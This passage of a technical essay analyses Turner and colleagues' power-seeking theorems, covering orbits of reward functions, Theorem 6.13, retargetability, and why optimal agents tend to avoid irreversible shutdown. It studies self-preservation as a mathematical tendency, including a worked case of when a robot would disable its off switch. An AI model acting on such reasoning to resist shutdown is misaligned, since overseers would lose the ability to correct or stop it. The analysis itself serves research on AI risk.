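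At the end of 2019, Turner still hoped that a general theorem might hold if it accounted for the starting state, but a later version of the paper has a counterexample. The agent can go up to a state where it stays forever, or go right, passing through two states in a row before choosing between two final states. Going right has more POWER at every discount factor because it leaves a choice open. Yet with the x² distribution and γ = 0.12, going up is more likely to be optimal.

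Turner and colleagues put the probability of going up at about 91%, which is too high. Going up is optimal only if its reward exceeds 0.88 times the reward of the first state on the right plus some smaller terms. Even without the smaller terms, the probability would be at most 61%. The full calculation gives about 51%, which still refutes the general claim, but the counterexample involves shortsighted agents. In the same environment, a farsighted agent chooses among three 1-cycles, two of them on the right, so by Lemma 49 it goes right with probability ⅔.

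## Permuting rewards to say what holds for most reward functions

The IID results don't apply if we have a more specific belief about an agent's goal, such as that its designers gave shutdown a high reward. In the 2021 version of their paper, Turner and colleagues dropped the IID assumption. They start from any reward function, or any probability distribution over reward functions, and rearrange which states get which rewards. If the environment has the right symmetry, at least as many of the rearranged versions favour staying on as favour shutting down.

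### An orbit with six members

A permutation φ of the states gives each state a destination, and no two states share one. Applying φ to a reward function R moves each state's reward to that state's destination, producing a new reward function φ·R. The orbit of R is the set of all such φ·R. Thorstad calls the model "orbital" because it uses orbits to turn a claim about most reward functions into a claim about most ways of permuting the rewards.

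Suppose a robot can shut down at once or go to a junction, from which it enters a workshop or a garden. Shutdown, the workshop and the garden are terminal states with rewards 0, 1 and 2 in some order. If we ignore the start and the junction for now, the orbit has six members.

| Shutdown | Workshop | Garden | Best final state | Best after shutdown and workshop swap rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
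| 2 | 1 | 0 | shutdown | workshop |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | shutdown | workshop |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | workshop | shutdown |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | workshop | shutdown |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | garden | garden |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | garden | garden |

Going on is best for four members and shutting down for two. Only the order of the rewards matters here, so any three different rewards, such as 0, 1 and 1,000, would give the same count. A designer who wants this robot to shut down therefore has to control which state gets which reward, not just which numbers are used.

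The full definition permutes rewards among all the states, including the start and the junction, whose rewards don't affect the long-run average. If those two states initially have a reward of 0, the orbit has 20 members. Going on is optimal for 12 of them and shutdown for six. In the remaining two, the three terminal states tie at 0 because the start and the junction have the rewards of 1 and 2.

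### Why one swap settles the count

An involution is a permutation that is its own inverse, so it swaps some pairs of states and leaves the rest in place. The last column of the table shows the effect of the involution that swaps shutdown with the workshop. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, the swap gives that reward to the workshop, and going on becomes best. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, because swapping again recovers each original. So at least as many reward functions in the orbit favour going on as favour shutdown, and we can know this without listing them.

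The argument doesn't work in the other direction, because when the garden has the highest reward, going on is best both before and after the swap. These two cases are why going on is best for most of the permuted reward functions.

Turner and colleagues state the general version as Lemma E.16. Let f₁ and f₂ be any two quantities that depend on the reward function, such as the best average reward the agent can get by going on and by shutting down. Suppose a single permutation turns every reward function with f₁ < f₂ into one with f₁ > f₂. Then, for every reward function R,

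|{R′ in the orbit of R : f₁(R′) > f₂(R′)}| ≥ |{R′ in the orbit of R : f₁(R′) < f₂(R′)}|

where the bars mean the number of members in the set. This inequality is also their definition of "f₁ is at least f₂ for most reward functions" (Definition 6.5). They compare it to a vote in which each member of the orbit counts for the option it makes strictly better, and the lemma gives a condition under which an option can't lose in any orbit.

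The same permutation has to work for every member of an orbit. If each reward function had its own permutation, many functions that favour shutdown could map to the same function that favours going on, so the mapping would not show that at least as many functions favour going on as favour shutdown.

### When one set of options contains a copy of another

An agent that shuts down has only one possible future, so a single swap is enough to match that future. If both options allow several futures, the match must cover all the futures of the option with fewer. Turner and colleagues represent each future as a vector, either a visit distribution or an RSD, and a permutation of the states rearranges the vector's entries. One set of vectors contains a copy of another if an involution maps the second set onto part of the first.

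In the eight-state environment, an agent at left-stay can remain there or alternate with left-pass. An agent at right-lower can remain there, alternate with right-upper, or move to right-upper and stay. The involution that swaps left-stay with right-lower and left-pass with right-upper maps both left futures to the first two right futures. The right therefore contains a copy of the left's futures, plus the one in which the agent moves to right-upper and stays.

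To see what this does to the rewards, suppose left-stay pays 3, left-pass 7, right-lower 4 and right-upper 2.

| | Best long-run average from left-stay | Best long-run average from right-lower |
|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 5 | 4 |
| After the swap | 4 | 7 |

The left is better before the swap and the right is better after it. This reversal happens for every reward function that favours the left, because two facts always hold. After the swap, the agent on the right can do at least as well as the agent on the left did before, since it can follow the copied future. And after the swap, the agent on the left can do no better than the agent on the right did before, since everything it can do has a counterpart there. Together these give

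left after ≤ right before < left before ≤ right after

which in the example is 4 ≤ 4 < 5 ≤ 7. The argument works at every discount factor if discounted values replace the long-run averages.

The first inequality in the chain requires the permutation to be an involution, because it uses the map in both directions. A rotation would not be enough. Suppose shutdown, the workshop and the garden have rewards of 1, 0 and 2, so shutdown beats the workshop. If a permutation sends shutdown to the workshop, the workshop to the garden and the garden to shutdown, then shutdown gets the garden's 2 and the workshop gets shutdown's 1, so shutdown still beats the workshop. But if two options have no states in common, requiring an involution doesn't rule out any cases, because any permutation that matches them can be replaced by one that swaps each matched pair and leaves every other state alone.

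### Permuting a belief about the reward function

The same definitions apply to a probability distribution over reward functions, which can represent someone's beliefs about an agent's goal. Suppose a person thinks that the reward of shutdown is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, and that the rewards of the workshop and the garden are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, all independently. Shutdown is best with probability 2/3. The orbit of this belief has two other members, in which the workshop or the garden has the wider range instead, and under each of these shutdown is best with probability only 1/6. Going on is therefore more likely to be best under two of the three distributions, but this doesn't show that the person's actual belief is mistaken.

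If the rewards are IID, permuting them leaves the distribution unchanged, so its orbit has one member. Anything that holds for most distributions must then hold for every IID distribution (Lemma B.3 of the paper). The comparison between continuing and shutting down under IID rewards is therefore a special case of the orbit result.

One-member orbits also make it easy to refute a claim about most distributions, since a single IID counterexample is enough. In Shah's example, trade school has more POWER than college but is the optimal choice for only one student in three. Turner and colleagues use an environment with the same numbers to show that an action can lead to more POWER for most distributions without being optimal for most of them.

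At the opposite extreme, a distribution can put all its probability on one reward function, so the results also cover cases where people know exactly what the agent is optimising.

### How little "most" guarantees

The relation requires only that an option be better for at least half of the untied members of each orbit. If the robot could choose only between shutdown and the workshop, each would be better for half of the untied members in every orbit, so by this definition each would be at least as good as the other for most reward functions. An orbit in which every member ties also satisfies the definition. Lemma B.2 counts ties as agreement and guarantees that the favoured option is at least as good as the other for at least half of all members of an orbit.

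For cases where the larger set has a useful option to spare, Turner and colleagues also prove a stricter result, that the reverse relation cannot be said to hold for most distributions. This adds less than it may seem to, because the proof needs only one orbit in which the larger set strictly wins, and the one-member orbit of an IID distribution provides it. Other orbits may still be evenly split or tied throughout.

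The comparisons also hold only in pairs, according to a footnote in the paper. Most distributions give shutdown no more POWER than left-stay, and most give left-stay no more than right-lower, but these need not be the same distributions. In the table of six members, for example, the workshop beats shutdown in three members and the garden beats the workshop in three, so both comparisons satisfy the definition. But only one member ranks all three in the order shutdown, workshop, garden, from lowest to highest.

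Finally, every member of an orbit counts equally by stipulation, however likely or unlikely anyone is to specify it in practice.

### More copies give larger majorities

A bare majority of reward functions would be a weak basis for predicting what an agent will do, but Turner and colleagues suspected that the true majorities are often much larger. They asked whether a theorem that holds for a million involutions implies a stronger tendency than one that holds for a single involution. Specifically, they conjectured that if going right leads to 500 times as many options as going left, then going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

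The six-member orbit shows why this is plausible. Swapping shutdown with the workshop turns the two members that favour shutdown into two that favour going on, and swapping shutdown with the garden turns them into two others that also favour going on. Each member that favours shutdown therefore corresponds to two that favour going on. Turner's post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* makes the same argument about a choice between candy now and chocolate or a hug later.

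Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general theorem. Suppose that for each orbit there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

1. Each permutation turns every member that favours the smaller option into one that favours the larger option.
2. The resulting reward functions all belong to the set under consideration.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same reward function, even when they start from different members that favour the smaller option.

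Then every orbit has at least n times as many members that favour the larger option as members that favour the smaller one. The proof extends Lemma E.16. Each permutation maps the members that favour the smaller option to an equally large batch that favours the larger one, and the third condition keeps the batches from overlapping. The larger option is therefore no worse than the smaller one for at least n/(n + 1) of the members of every orbit.

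The second condition matters when some reward functions are ruled out. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), which builds on the theorem, likewise counts only the permutations that stay within a given set of reward functions. In the robot example, if the designers would never give the workshop or the garden a reward above 1, only the first two rows of the table remain, and both favour shutdown. The theorem then doesn't apply, because both swaps produce reward functions the designers have ruled out.

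Without the third condition, even a million involutions would not guarantee a majority. Suppose a robot can either shut down or walk along a corridor of thirteen states to a workshop, its only other final state. An involution that matches shutdown with the workshop has to swap those two states, but it can do anything to the other fourteen. There are 2,390,480 such involutions, yet shutdown and the workshop are each optimal for exactly half of the untied reward functions in every orbit. The involutions differ only in how they rearrange rewards that don't affect the long-run average, so they all count the same alternative. The majority increases with the number of separate copies, not the number of involutions.

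In the eight-state environment, an agent that avoids shutdown can reach three other 1-cycles: left-stay, right-upper and right-lower. Each can be swapped separately with shutdown, so n is 3, and avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit. In the grid world with eleven squares, n is 10 and the share is at least 10/11. An IID distribution gives every member of an orbit the same weight, so these bounds also apply to IID rewards. Ties have probability zero when the distribution is continuous, so the bounds imply the earlier finding that shutdown is best in the eight-state environment with probability at most 1/4.

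Because n has to be a whole number, the theorem gives a slightly weaker bound when the larger set doesn't divide evenly into copies. In Turner's example, an agent has two possible final states if it dies and 51 if it lives. Only 25 separate pairs fit into the 51, so the theorem guarantees that living is at least as good for 25/26 of every orbit, or 96.15%. Turner conjectured that the correct bound uses the ratio 51/2 directly, which would give 51/53, or 96.23%. This holds when the 53 final states all have different rewards. Each state then has the highest reward in the same number of the orbit's members, so living is best in exactly 51/53 of them. The conjecture also covers more complicated sets of options, where this count doesn't work.

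Larger majorities also reduce the problem with pairwise comparisons. If two comparisons each hold for half of an orbit, there may be no member for which both hold. If each holds for 99%, both hold together for at least 98%. Turner's post similarly argues that if death is strictly worse than some alternative for 99.99% of the variants of a reward function, then for those variants it should be optimal to avoid death in every situation the agent faces. This is true only while the agent can still reach something better than death. In a part of the environment with few ways out, death may be the best option left.

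In May 2023 Turner added a note to the post saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment", partly because real systems do not have optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem does not require optimal policies. It applies to any procedure they call retargetable, meaning one that takes in a setting, such as a reward function, and assigns a probability to each option, where permuting the setting redirects the choice as the three conditions describe.

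An agent that seeks the lowest reward is retargetable too. Shutdown has the lowest reward in two of the table's six members, so this agent also avoids shutdown in the other four. In a video game with five possible first moves, a simple learning algorithm can try each move and then keep the one that gave the highest reward. Take any one of the five moves. Given enough trials, the algorithm is more likely to choose one of the other four than that move in some members of each orbit, and these are at least four times as many as the members in which that move is more likely. A program that shuts down at every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

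## The theorem on larger sets of cycles and its proof

Swapping rewards is enough to compare two options, but an agent usually has more than two. A farsighted agent ends up in a given set of cycles only if that set contains the best cycle of all, so the other options matter too. Turner and colleagues account for them in Theorem 6.13, their central result about cycles. Besides the matching of the two sets, the theorem requires that they share no states with any other cycle worth choosing.

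### The statement

Let D and D′ be two sets of RSDs available from the same starting state. Let P(D) be the probability that D contains an RSD with the highest average reward available from that state, when the reward function comes from some probability distribution. If the reward function is known, P(D) is 1 or 0. The theorem has two conditions.

1. **Copy.** D contains a copy of D′, so some involution φ of the states turns every RSD in D′ into one in D.
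2. **Disjointness.** Every non-dominated RSD outside D and D′ shares no state with any RSD inside them. Turner and colleagues express this by requiring the vectors to be orthogonal. RSDs have no negative entries, so their dot product is zero exactly when no state has a positive share in both.

If both hold, then

P(D) ≥ P(D′) for most distributions over reward functions

where "most" has the orbit meaning defined earlier.

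In the eight-state environment, let D be the three RSDs of the right room and D′ the two RSDs of the left room. The involution that swaps left-stay with right-lower and left-pass with right-upper maps D′ into D. The only other non-dominated RSD is shutdown, which shares no state with either room. So in every orbit, the right room is the best place to end up for at least as many reward functions as the left room is. This agrees with the earlier probabilities under uniform IID rewards, which were 47.1% for the right room and 29.4% for the left.

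A set with more members is not necessarily "larger" in this sense. For example, a set of ten separate two-state loops does not contain a copy of a single 1-cycle. An agent in a 1-cycle spends all its time in one state, while an agent in a two-state loop spends half its time in each state, and permuting the states cannot turn one distribution into the other.

Turner and colleagues expect copies to be common in the environments that reinforcement learning researchers use, because those environments tend to be spatially regular. If a robot can move around three similar rooms, its position consists of a room number and a place within the room, and changing the room number turns the cycles of one room into those of another. The disjointness condition still needs checking, because a patrol route through two rooms belongs to neither room's set but shares states with both. If the robot can stop anywhere,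 every such route is dominated and doesn't prevent the theorem from applying. But if the robot has to keep moving, the route may be the best option for some reward functions, in which case the theorem no longer applies to the rooms taken separately.

### The proof

The table gives the average reward of each RSD in the eight-state environment when the reward is 3 for left-stay, 7 for left-pass, 4 for right-lower, 2 for right-upper and 4.5 for shutdown.

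| RSD | Role | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| left-stay | in D′ | 3 | 4 |
| left loop | in D′ | **5** | 3 |
| right-lower | copy of left-stay | 4 | 3 |
| right loop | copy of left loop | 3 | 5 |
| right-upper | spare member of D | 2 | **7** |
| shutdown | outside both sets | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The involution φ may also move states unrelated to the comparison. The proof therefore replaces it with φ′, which acts like φ on the states used by D′ and its copy and leaves every other state in place. Since φ exchanges the states of D′ with those of the copy, φ′ is still an involution and still turns D′ into the copy.

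The published proof has a small error here because it applies φ to all the states in D and D′, including those in spare members of D. Suppose D′ is shutdown, D consists of the two 1-cycles in the right room, and φ swaps shutdown with right-upper and right-lower with start. The published rule sends right-lower to start but also leaves start fixed, so it is not a permutation. The theorem still holds, because restricting φ to the states of D′ and its copy fixes the proof.

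The disjointness condition ensures that every non-dominated RSD outside the two sets uses only states that φ′ leaves fixed. Applying φ′ therefore leaves its average reward unchanged, as with the 4.5 for shutdown.

**If D′ contains a best RSD before the swap, D contains one after it.** Before the swap, the best member of D′ is at least as good as every copy and every outsider. The swap exchanges the values of D′ and the copies and leaves the outsiders' values unchanged. So after the swap, some copy is at least as good as every member of D′ and every outsider, as the right loop is with a value of 5. A spare member may be better still, as right-upper is with a value of 7, but it also belongs to D. Dominated RSDs outside the two sets can be ignored, because removing them never changes the highest attainable average.

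Suppose a reward function strictly favours D′, meaning that D′ contains a best RSD and D does not. By the previous step, D contains a best RSD after the swap. D′ does not, because if it did, a second swap would restore the original rewards and, by the same step, put a best RSD in D, contradicting the assumption. The swapped reward function therefore strictly favours D. The same φ′ works for every reward function, so the voting lemma (Lemma E.16) gives the theorem.

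For a distribution over reward functions, the argument has the same form as the earlier chain of values, with probabilities in their place:

P(D′) after ≤ P(D) before < P(D′) before ≤ P(D) after

Turner's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, restates the theorem and tightens the definition behind this step. The tighter definition requires the collection of distributions under consideration to be closed under permutation, so a swap never produces a distribution outside the collection.

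The proof works under a slightly weaker disjointness condition. Only D′ and its copy must share no states with the outsiders, because φ′ fixes every state that appears only in spare members of D.

If D has a spare non-dominated member, such as right-upper here, the stricter result also applies, and the reverse relation does not hold for most distributions.

### Why the sets must not share states with other cycles

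If we remove the right room from the eight-state environment, the agent can shut down, stay in left-stay, or alternate between left-stay and left-pass. We call the shutdown state a, left-stay b and left-pass c, so a and b are 1-cycles, and b and c form a 2-cycle.

The copy condition alone is not enough for the theorem. Swapping a and b turns each 1-cycle into the other, so each is a copy of the other. If that were enough, the theorem would hold in both directions, and a and b would be equally likely to be best under every IID distribution. But with uniform rewards, the probability of being best is 5/12 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/4 for the loop.

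To derive them, rank the three rewards as low, middle and high. The six possible orders are equally likely.

| a | b | c | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | middle | low | a |
| high | low | middle | a |
| middle | high | low | b |
| low | high | middle | b |
| low | middle | high | loop |
| middle | low | high | a or the loop |

In the last row, a is best if the middle reward is above the average of the other two, and the loop is best if it is below. For uniform rewards the two cases are equally likely, because replacing each reward x with 1 − x turns one into the other. So a is best in two and a half of the six rows, b in two, and the loop in one and a half.

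The last row is also where the proof breaks down. Suppose a has reward 5, b has reward 1 and c has reward 7. The loop averages 4, so a is best. After a and b swap rewards, b has reward 5, but the loop averages 6 and is now best. The swap raises the loop's average as well as b's reward, so a reward function that favoured a becomes one that favours neither a nor b. Among the six arrangements of 1, 5 and 7, a is best in three, b in two and the loop in one.

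The same effect appears in the full eight-state environment. With uniform rewards, staying in left-stay is best with probability 20%, compared with 23.5% for shutdown, although each is a single 1-cycle. Right-upper has the same 23.5% probability as shutdown. A loop also passes through right-upper, but that loop is dominated, so it does not reduce right-upper's probability of being best.

Grouping overlapping cycles solves this problem. In the three-state example, let D contain b and the loop, and let D′ contain only a. No other RSDs remain, both conditions hold, and the theorem's conclusion that D is favoured is correct, since D has probability 7/12 against 5/12 for D′.

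### One cycle against all the rest

Corollary 6.14, the result that bears on shutdown, is the extreme case of this grouping. Let x and y be two different 1-cycles that the agent can reach with certainty. Let D′ contain only the RSD that stays in x, and let D contain every other RSD available from the start.

Swapping x with y provides the copy. Disjointness holds automatically, because D and D′ together include every RSD and leave no outsiders. It makes no difference how the remaining cycles overlap with one another. The theorem then gives

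P(all RSDs except x) ≥ P(x) for most distributions over reward functions

For a known reward function, this is the earlier swap of shutdown and the workshop, now with any number of other cycles available.

If the agent can reach a third 1-cycle with certainty, that cycle is an extra non-dominated member of D, so the reverse relation does not hold. The majority grows with more 1-cycles because Turner and Tadepalli's ratio of at least n to 1 for n separate copies applies under the same disjointness condition.

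The corollary applies to any given 1-cycle, including shutdown, right-upper, or a robot standing in one particular corner. If an agent can choose from a thousand 1-cycles, it will usually end up somewhere other than the one an observer names in advance.

### Why a terminal state is different

By the corollary, average-optimal robots tend not to stay forever on one exact spot in the middle of a room, but they may cross it many times on the way to other places. Concluding that a robot never visits a spot, rather than just that it doesn't end up there, takes a further step, which Turner and colleagues make separately.

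The step relies on the definition of a terminal state. Shutdown has no exit, so an agent that enters it stays there. In a deterministic environment, if the best cycle is elsewhere and shutdown does not tie with it, every average-optimal policy never enters shutdown. Thorstad combines the two steps in the statement that agents tend to avoid 1-cycles. This statement works under Thorstad's narrower definition of a 1-cycle, but under Turner's definition it would wrongly include the middle of the room.

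Thorstad also writes that it takes "a very particular reward function" to encourage shutdown. How particular it must be depends on the environment. In the eight-state example, nearly a quarter of uniformly drawn reward functions encourage shutdown.

Turner and Tadepalli had to make a similar inference about Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game in which the player explores a temple. They wanted to show that reward-maximising agents tend to leave the first room, but their theorem covered only what the agent observes at the last time step. An agent could leave, come back and finish on a screen that it could also have reached by staying. So they counted only the final screens that an agent can't reach without leaving. Finishing on one of these implies having left, just as finishing in another cycle implies never having entered shutdown, so the probability of leaving is at least the probability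 of finishing on one of these screens.

Turner and colleagues' main illustration is Pac-Man. They keep the game's rules but discard its score, so any reward function over screens is allowed. In their example, if the player goes left, a ghost catches them and the game stays forever on a "game over" screen showing the final position. The other directions lead to thousands of RSDs.

The corollary applies with x as the game-over screen on the left. For most reward functions, a different RSD is best, and the player cannot reach it by going left, so going left is not average-optimal. This holds even though hardly any of these reward functions resemble the game's real score. If the player can reach a thousand other final screens with certainty, then by Turner and Tadepalli's version, avoiding the ghost is at least as good as going left for at least 1,000/1,001 of each orbit.

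The conclusion concerns dying immediately. Many of the alternatives are also game-over screens, which the player reaches by dying later in another position, and how much they should count depends on how the modeller represents death. The argument also requires that the player can reach at least one alternative 1-cycle with certainty, so the ghosts must move predictably.

### When escape can fail

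The theorem can apply even when actions have random outcomes. Suppose one action leads to state e with probability 0.7 and to f with probability 0.3. A second action leads to g or h with the same probabilities, and a third to i or j, with all six states terminal. Swapping e with g and f with h turns the first gamble into the second, so the second and third gambles together contain a copy of the first. The probabilities must match exactly. If they were 0.71 and 0.29 in the second and third gambles, no permutation would turn the first gamble's vector into either of the others, and the theorem would not apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their condition hard to satisfy, and they leave sets of RSDs that are "almost similar" to future work.

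The most important case for shutdown is one where escape is risky. Suppose the robot can still shut down or head for a workshop or a garden, but each trip fails with probability p and leaves it in shutdown. Heading for the workshop then has an RSD of 1 − p on the workshop and p on shutdown, while shutting down has an RSD of 1 on shutdown. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, no permutation maps one RSD to the other. The corollary does not apply either, because the robot can no longer reach any 1-cycle other than shutdown with certainty.

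The preference for escape survives all the same. If S and W are the rewards of shutdown and the workshop, heading for the workshop has an average reward of

(1 − p)W + pS

which is greater than S exactly when W is greater than S. A failed trip costs nothing compared with shutting down voluntarily, since the robot ends up in the same state. So for every p below 1, going on is best for the same four of the six arrangements of rewards as before. The copy condition is sufficient for the result but not necessary.

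How often the robot actually escapes does change. With p = 0.9 and continuous IID rewards, trying to escape is optimal with probability 2/3, but a robot that acts optimally still ends up in shutdown 93% of the time. The corollary has a related weakness when chance is involved, because the RSDs "other than shutdown" include gambles that may well end in shutdown.

The preference for trying is less secure if failure leads somewhere worse. Suppose a failed trip wrecks the robot, and being wrecked is a fourth final state with its own reward. With uniform IID rewards, the probability that trying is best is 2/3 − p/6, which stays above one half. But some sets of rewards reverse the majority. If p = 0.2 and the four final states have rewards of 10, 9, 0 and −100 in some order, shutdown is best in 14 of the 24 arrangements and trying is best in 10. When the −100 falls on the wreck, the risk of failure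 makes shutdown best. When it falls on the workshop or the garden, only one destination is left worth trying for.

### The destination and the first move

Theorem 6.13 concerns where an agent ends up, which does not always determine what the agent does first. Turner and colleagues show this with an example about POWER, using a companion result, Proposition 6.12. By this proposition, if the RSDs available from one state contain a copy of the non-dominated RSDs available from another, then the first state has at least as much POWER as the second at γ = 1 for most distributions with bounded rewards.

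Proposition 6.12 has no disjointness condition because POWER is calculated separately for each state, so a third option cannot lower the POWER of either state being compared. With uniform IID rewards, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, left-stay 7/12 and right-lower 2/3.

The example, from Appendix B of the paper, has the same numbers as Shah's choice between trade school and college. Going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 but is optimal with probability only 1/3. Going northeast leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. These probabilities are limits as γ approaches 1, so small losses along the way still affect them.

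Going to the state with more POWER is therefore usually a detour. Turner and colleagues compare the probability of being optimal to a median and POWER to a mean. The probability depends only on how many reward functions make an option optimal, whereas POWER also depends on how much the agent can gain.

Going north is always average-optimal, because every cycle worth choosing after going northeast is also available after going north. Going northeast is average-optimal only two times in three. Yet an agent that discounts even slightly would usually reject going north. Knowing which cycle is best is not enough to choose the first move, because both moves can lead to that cycle.

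The agent's destination does determine its first action when two actions lead to sets of cycles with nothing in common, as at a fork that the agent cannot return to. Immediate shutdown in a deterministic environment is an extreme case, since one branch leads to a single state that the agent cannot leave. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* defines the problem this way, with one action leading with certainty to a terminal state and every other action counting as avoiding shutdown. It compares the terminal state with a state to which some policy is certain to return, because the expected discounted number of visits to such a state grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

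## Why the result needs choices that cannot be undone

The theorem on cycles restricts an agent's first move only if that move permanently rules out some cycles. An agent that can always return to where it started can make a bad move, or even shut down and reliably restart, and still reach the best cycle. After a permanent shutdown, an agent cannot reach any other cycle.

### When every state can reach every other

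An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy can take the agent from the first to the second. A weakly communicating MDP can also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) traces the concepts to Bather in 1973 and Platzman in 1977.

In a deterministic communicating environment, the same RSDs are available from every state, because the agent can reach any cycle and then follow it. With random transitions, an RSD can mix several cycles in proportions that depend on the starting state. Such a mixture is never strictly best, because its average reward lies between those of its cycles, and the agent can reach any one of these cycles with certainty by continuing to try. The non-dominated RSDs are therefore still the same from every state, and so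 is the best attainable average reward.

No single event can change that best average. If the agent in the eleven-state grid could walk out of the terminal square, it would still be unlikely to settle there, but one visit would delay it by only a few steps. Yu and Heidt (2026) write in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* that "mistakes can always be undone" in weakly communicating environments.

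The eight-state environment is not even weakly communicating, because the agent can never leave shutdown or either room. If right-lower has reward 1 and every other state has reward 0, the best average reward is 1 from start but 0 from shutdown or the left room.

Researchers often call such environments multichain, but the word has two meanings. In the strict sense, an MDP is multichain if, under some policy, the agent can settle in any of two or more separate sets of states, depending on where it starts or on chance. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) point out in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that a communicating MDP can be multichain in this sense. For example, a robot that can move freely between two rooms may follow a policy of parking wherever it is. In the loose sense, used in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain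 MDPs* (2026), every MDP is multichain. Neither meaning implies that the agent faces an irreversible choice. However, an environment in which the agent can either shut down permanently or keep running forever cannot be weakly communicating.

### POWER on either side of a reversible step

Turner's POWER measure also changes little when the agent takes a step it can reverse. Suppose that two states, s and s′, can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and that all rewards lie between b and c. Proposition 5.5 of Turner and colleagues then gives

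|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ)

The proof works because an agent in the state with less POWER can first move to the other state. This delays the rewards available from that state by one step, during which the agent receives at least b instead of at most c. One step has a weight of 1 − γ in the normalised value, so the loss is at most (c − b)(1 − γ).

Left-stay and left-pass are neighbours of this kind. With uniform IID rewards between 0 and 1, their POWER is as follows.

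| γ | left-stay | left-pass | Difference | Limit from Proposition 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6111 | 0.5556 | 0.0556 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5877 | 0.5789 | 0.0088 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.5838 | 0.5829 | 0.0008 | 0.01 |

The difference disappears at γ = 1, whereas left-stay has more POWER than shutdown at every discount factor.

By the same argument, if each state can reach the other with certainty in k steps, the difference is at most (c − b)(1 − γᵏ). For twelve steps and γ = 0.999, this bound is about 1.2% of the reward range.

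### Forks and one-way doors

The theorem applies most directly at what Turner and colleagues call a fork in the road, where two actions lead to sets of RSDs that have no members in common and one set contains a copy of the other. For most reward functions, the action leading to the larger set is at least as good by the average criterion, and it also tends to lead to more POWER. The choice between left and right at start is a fork of this kind.

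Many irreversible choices are like one-way doors. An agent that has not gone through can still do so later, so it can reach the cycles beyond the door whether it goes through now or waits. Suppose m cycles are available only to an agent that stays, n cycles lie beyond the door, and all of them are 1-cycles with continuous IID rewards. Then the best cycle lies beyond the door with probability n/(m + n).

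| One-way step | Cycles it rules out (m) | Cycles beyond it (n) | Chance that the best is beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the terminal square of the eleven-state grid | 10 | 1 | 1/11 |
| Breaking a vase, for a robot that can stop in ten places | 10 | 10 | 1/2 |
| Driving on from the first of five places on a one-way street | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |

All three steps are irreversible, but the agent usually avoids only the first. Shutdown is a poor choice under most reward functions because the agent can reach so few states afterwards, and entering it matters because the agent cannot undo it. Turner and colleagues claim only that optimal policies tend not to break a vase immediately, and this table shows why the word "immediately" is needed. The robot can stop in the same ten places whether or not the vase is intact, so half of the reward functions favour breaking it at some point.

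Permanent shutdown also cannot be undone, whereas a running agent can usually shut down later. The corollary on 1-cycles still applies, because it compares shutdown with all the other RSDs together.

An online discussion of the paper included the example of a car on a street with five parking places. The car can park in any of them but cannot back up, and the last place represents shutdown. A critic in the discussion objected that reversible actions generally cause trouble for the paper's claims about power. The critic called an action reversible if the agent can later return to its present state, so parking on the street counts as reversible. When rewards are uniformly distributed, the first place has the most POWER at γ = 1, 5/6 against 4/5 for the second. Parking there therefore seeks power, but driving on is optimal with probability 4/5.

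Turner replied that the disjointness condition fails for this choice, because both the first place and the second lead to the places further down the street. The theorem still correctly predicts where the car ends up, since the last place is best only one time in five. Turner agreed that the paper should explain more clearly when its results apply, and said it focused on survival because death rules out every other outcome.

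The objection refutes a general claim that optimal agents seek power, but not the result on permanent shutdown. If the car could reverse between the first four places, all four would have the same POWER at γ = 1, and the theorem would give no reason to prefer any move among them. The step into the fifth place would still be irreversible and average-optimal only one time in five.

### A shutdown that ends

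Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step in a workshop and 0 everywhere else. Someone switches it off for ten steps and then restarts it in the start state, two steps from the workshop. The robot loses 12 units of reward, but a one-off loss does not affect the long-run average. A robot that maximizes average reward therefore has no reason to prevent the shutdown.

An agent that discounts still has a reason, but it is a limited one.

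| γ | Loss from permanent shutdown | Loss from the 12-step interruption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 11.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11.9 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 12.0 |

Dewanto and Gallagher give the formula behind this difference. As γ approaches 1, a policy's value is approximately

average reward / (1 − γ) + bias

where the bias is a fixed amount that reflects temporary gains and losses. A shutdown that ends changes only the bias, while a permanent one changes the average reward, so its cost grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

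This affects how much the robot should give up to stay on. Suppose it could disable its off switch by working for 20 steps without reward. At γ = 0.99, disabling the switch has a value of 81.8, compared with 88.6 for accepting the interruption and 0 for permanent shutdown. The robot should therefore disable the switch if shutdown is permanent but leave it alone if a restart is certain. If disabling it took only one step, it would be worthwhile in both cases.

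These calculations treat shutdown as an event that happens once. A fixed policy cannot represent a one-time choice to shut down at start, because it takes the same action on every visit. If that action is shutdown and the restart returns the robot to start, the robot shuts down and restarts forever.

Counting fixed policies can therefore be misleading. Suppose the earlier robot, which chooses between shutdown, a workshop and a garden, now returns to start one step after shutting down. The policy that chooses shutdown then alternates between start and shutdown forever, and with uniform rewards this loop is best with probability 7/24, or about 29%. The optimal policy avoids shutdown with probability about 71%, but this only means that the robot usually avoids shutting down over and over, since a single shutdown would leave all its options open.

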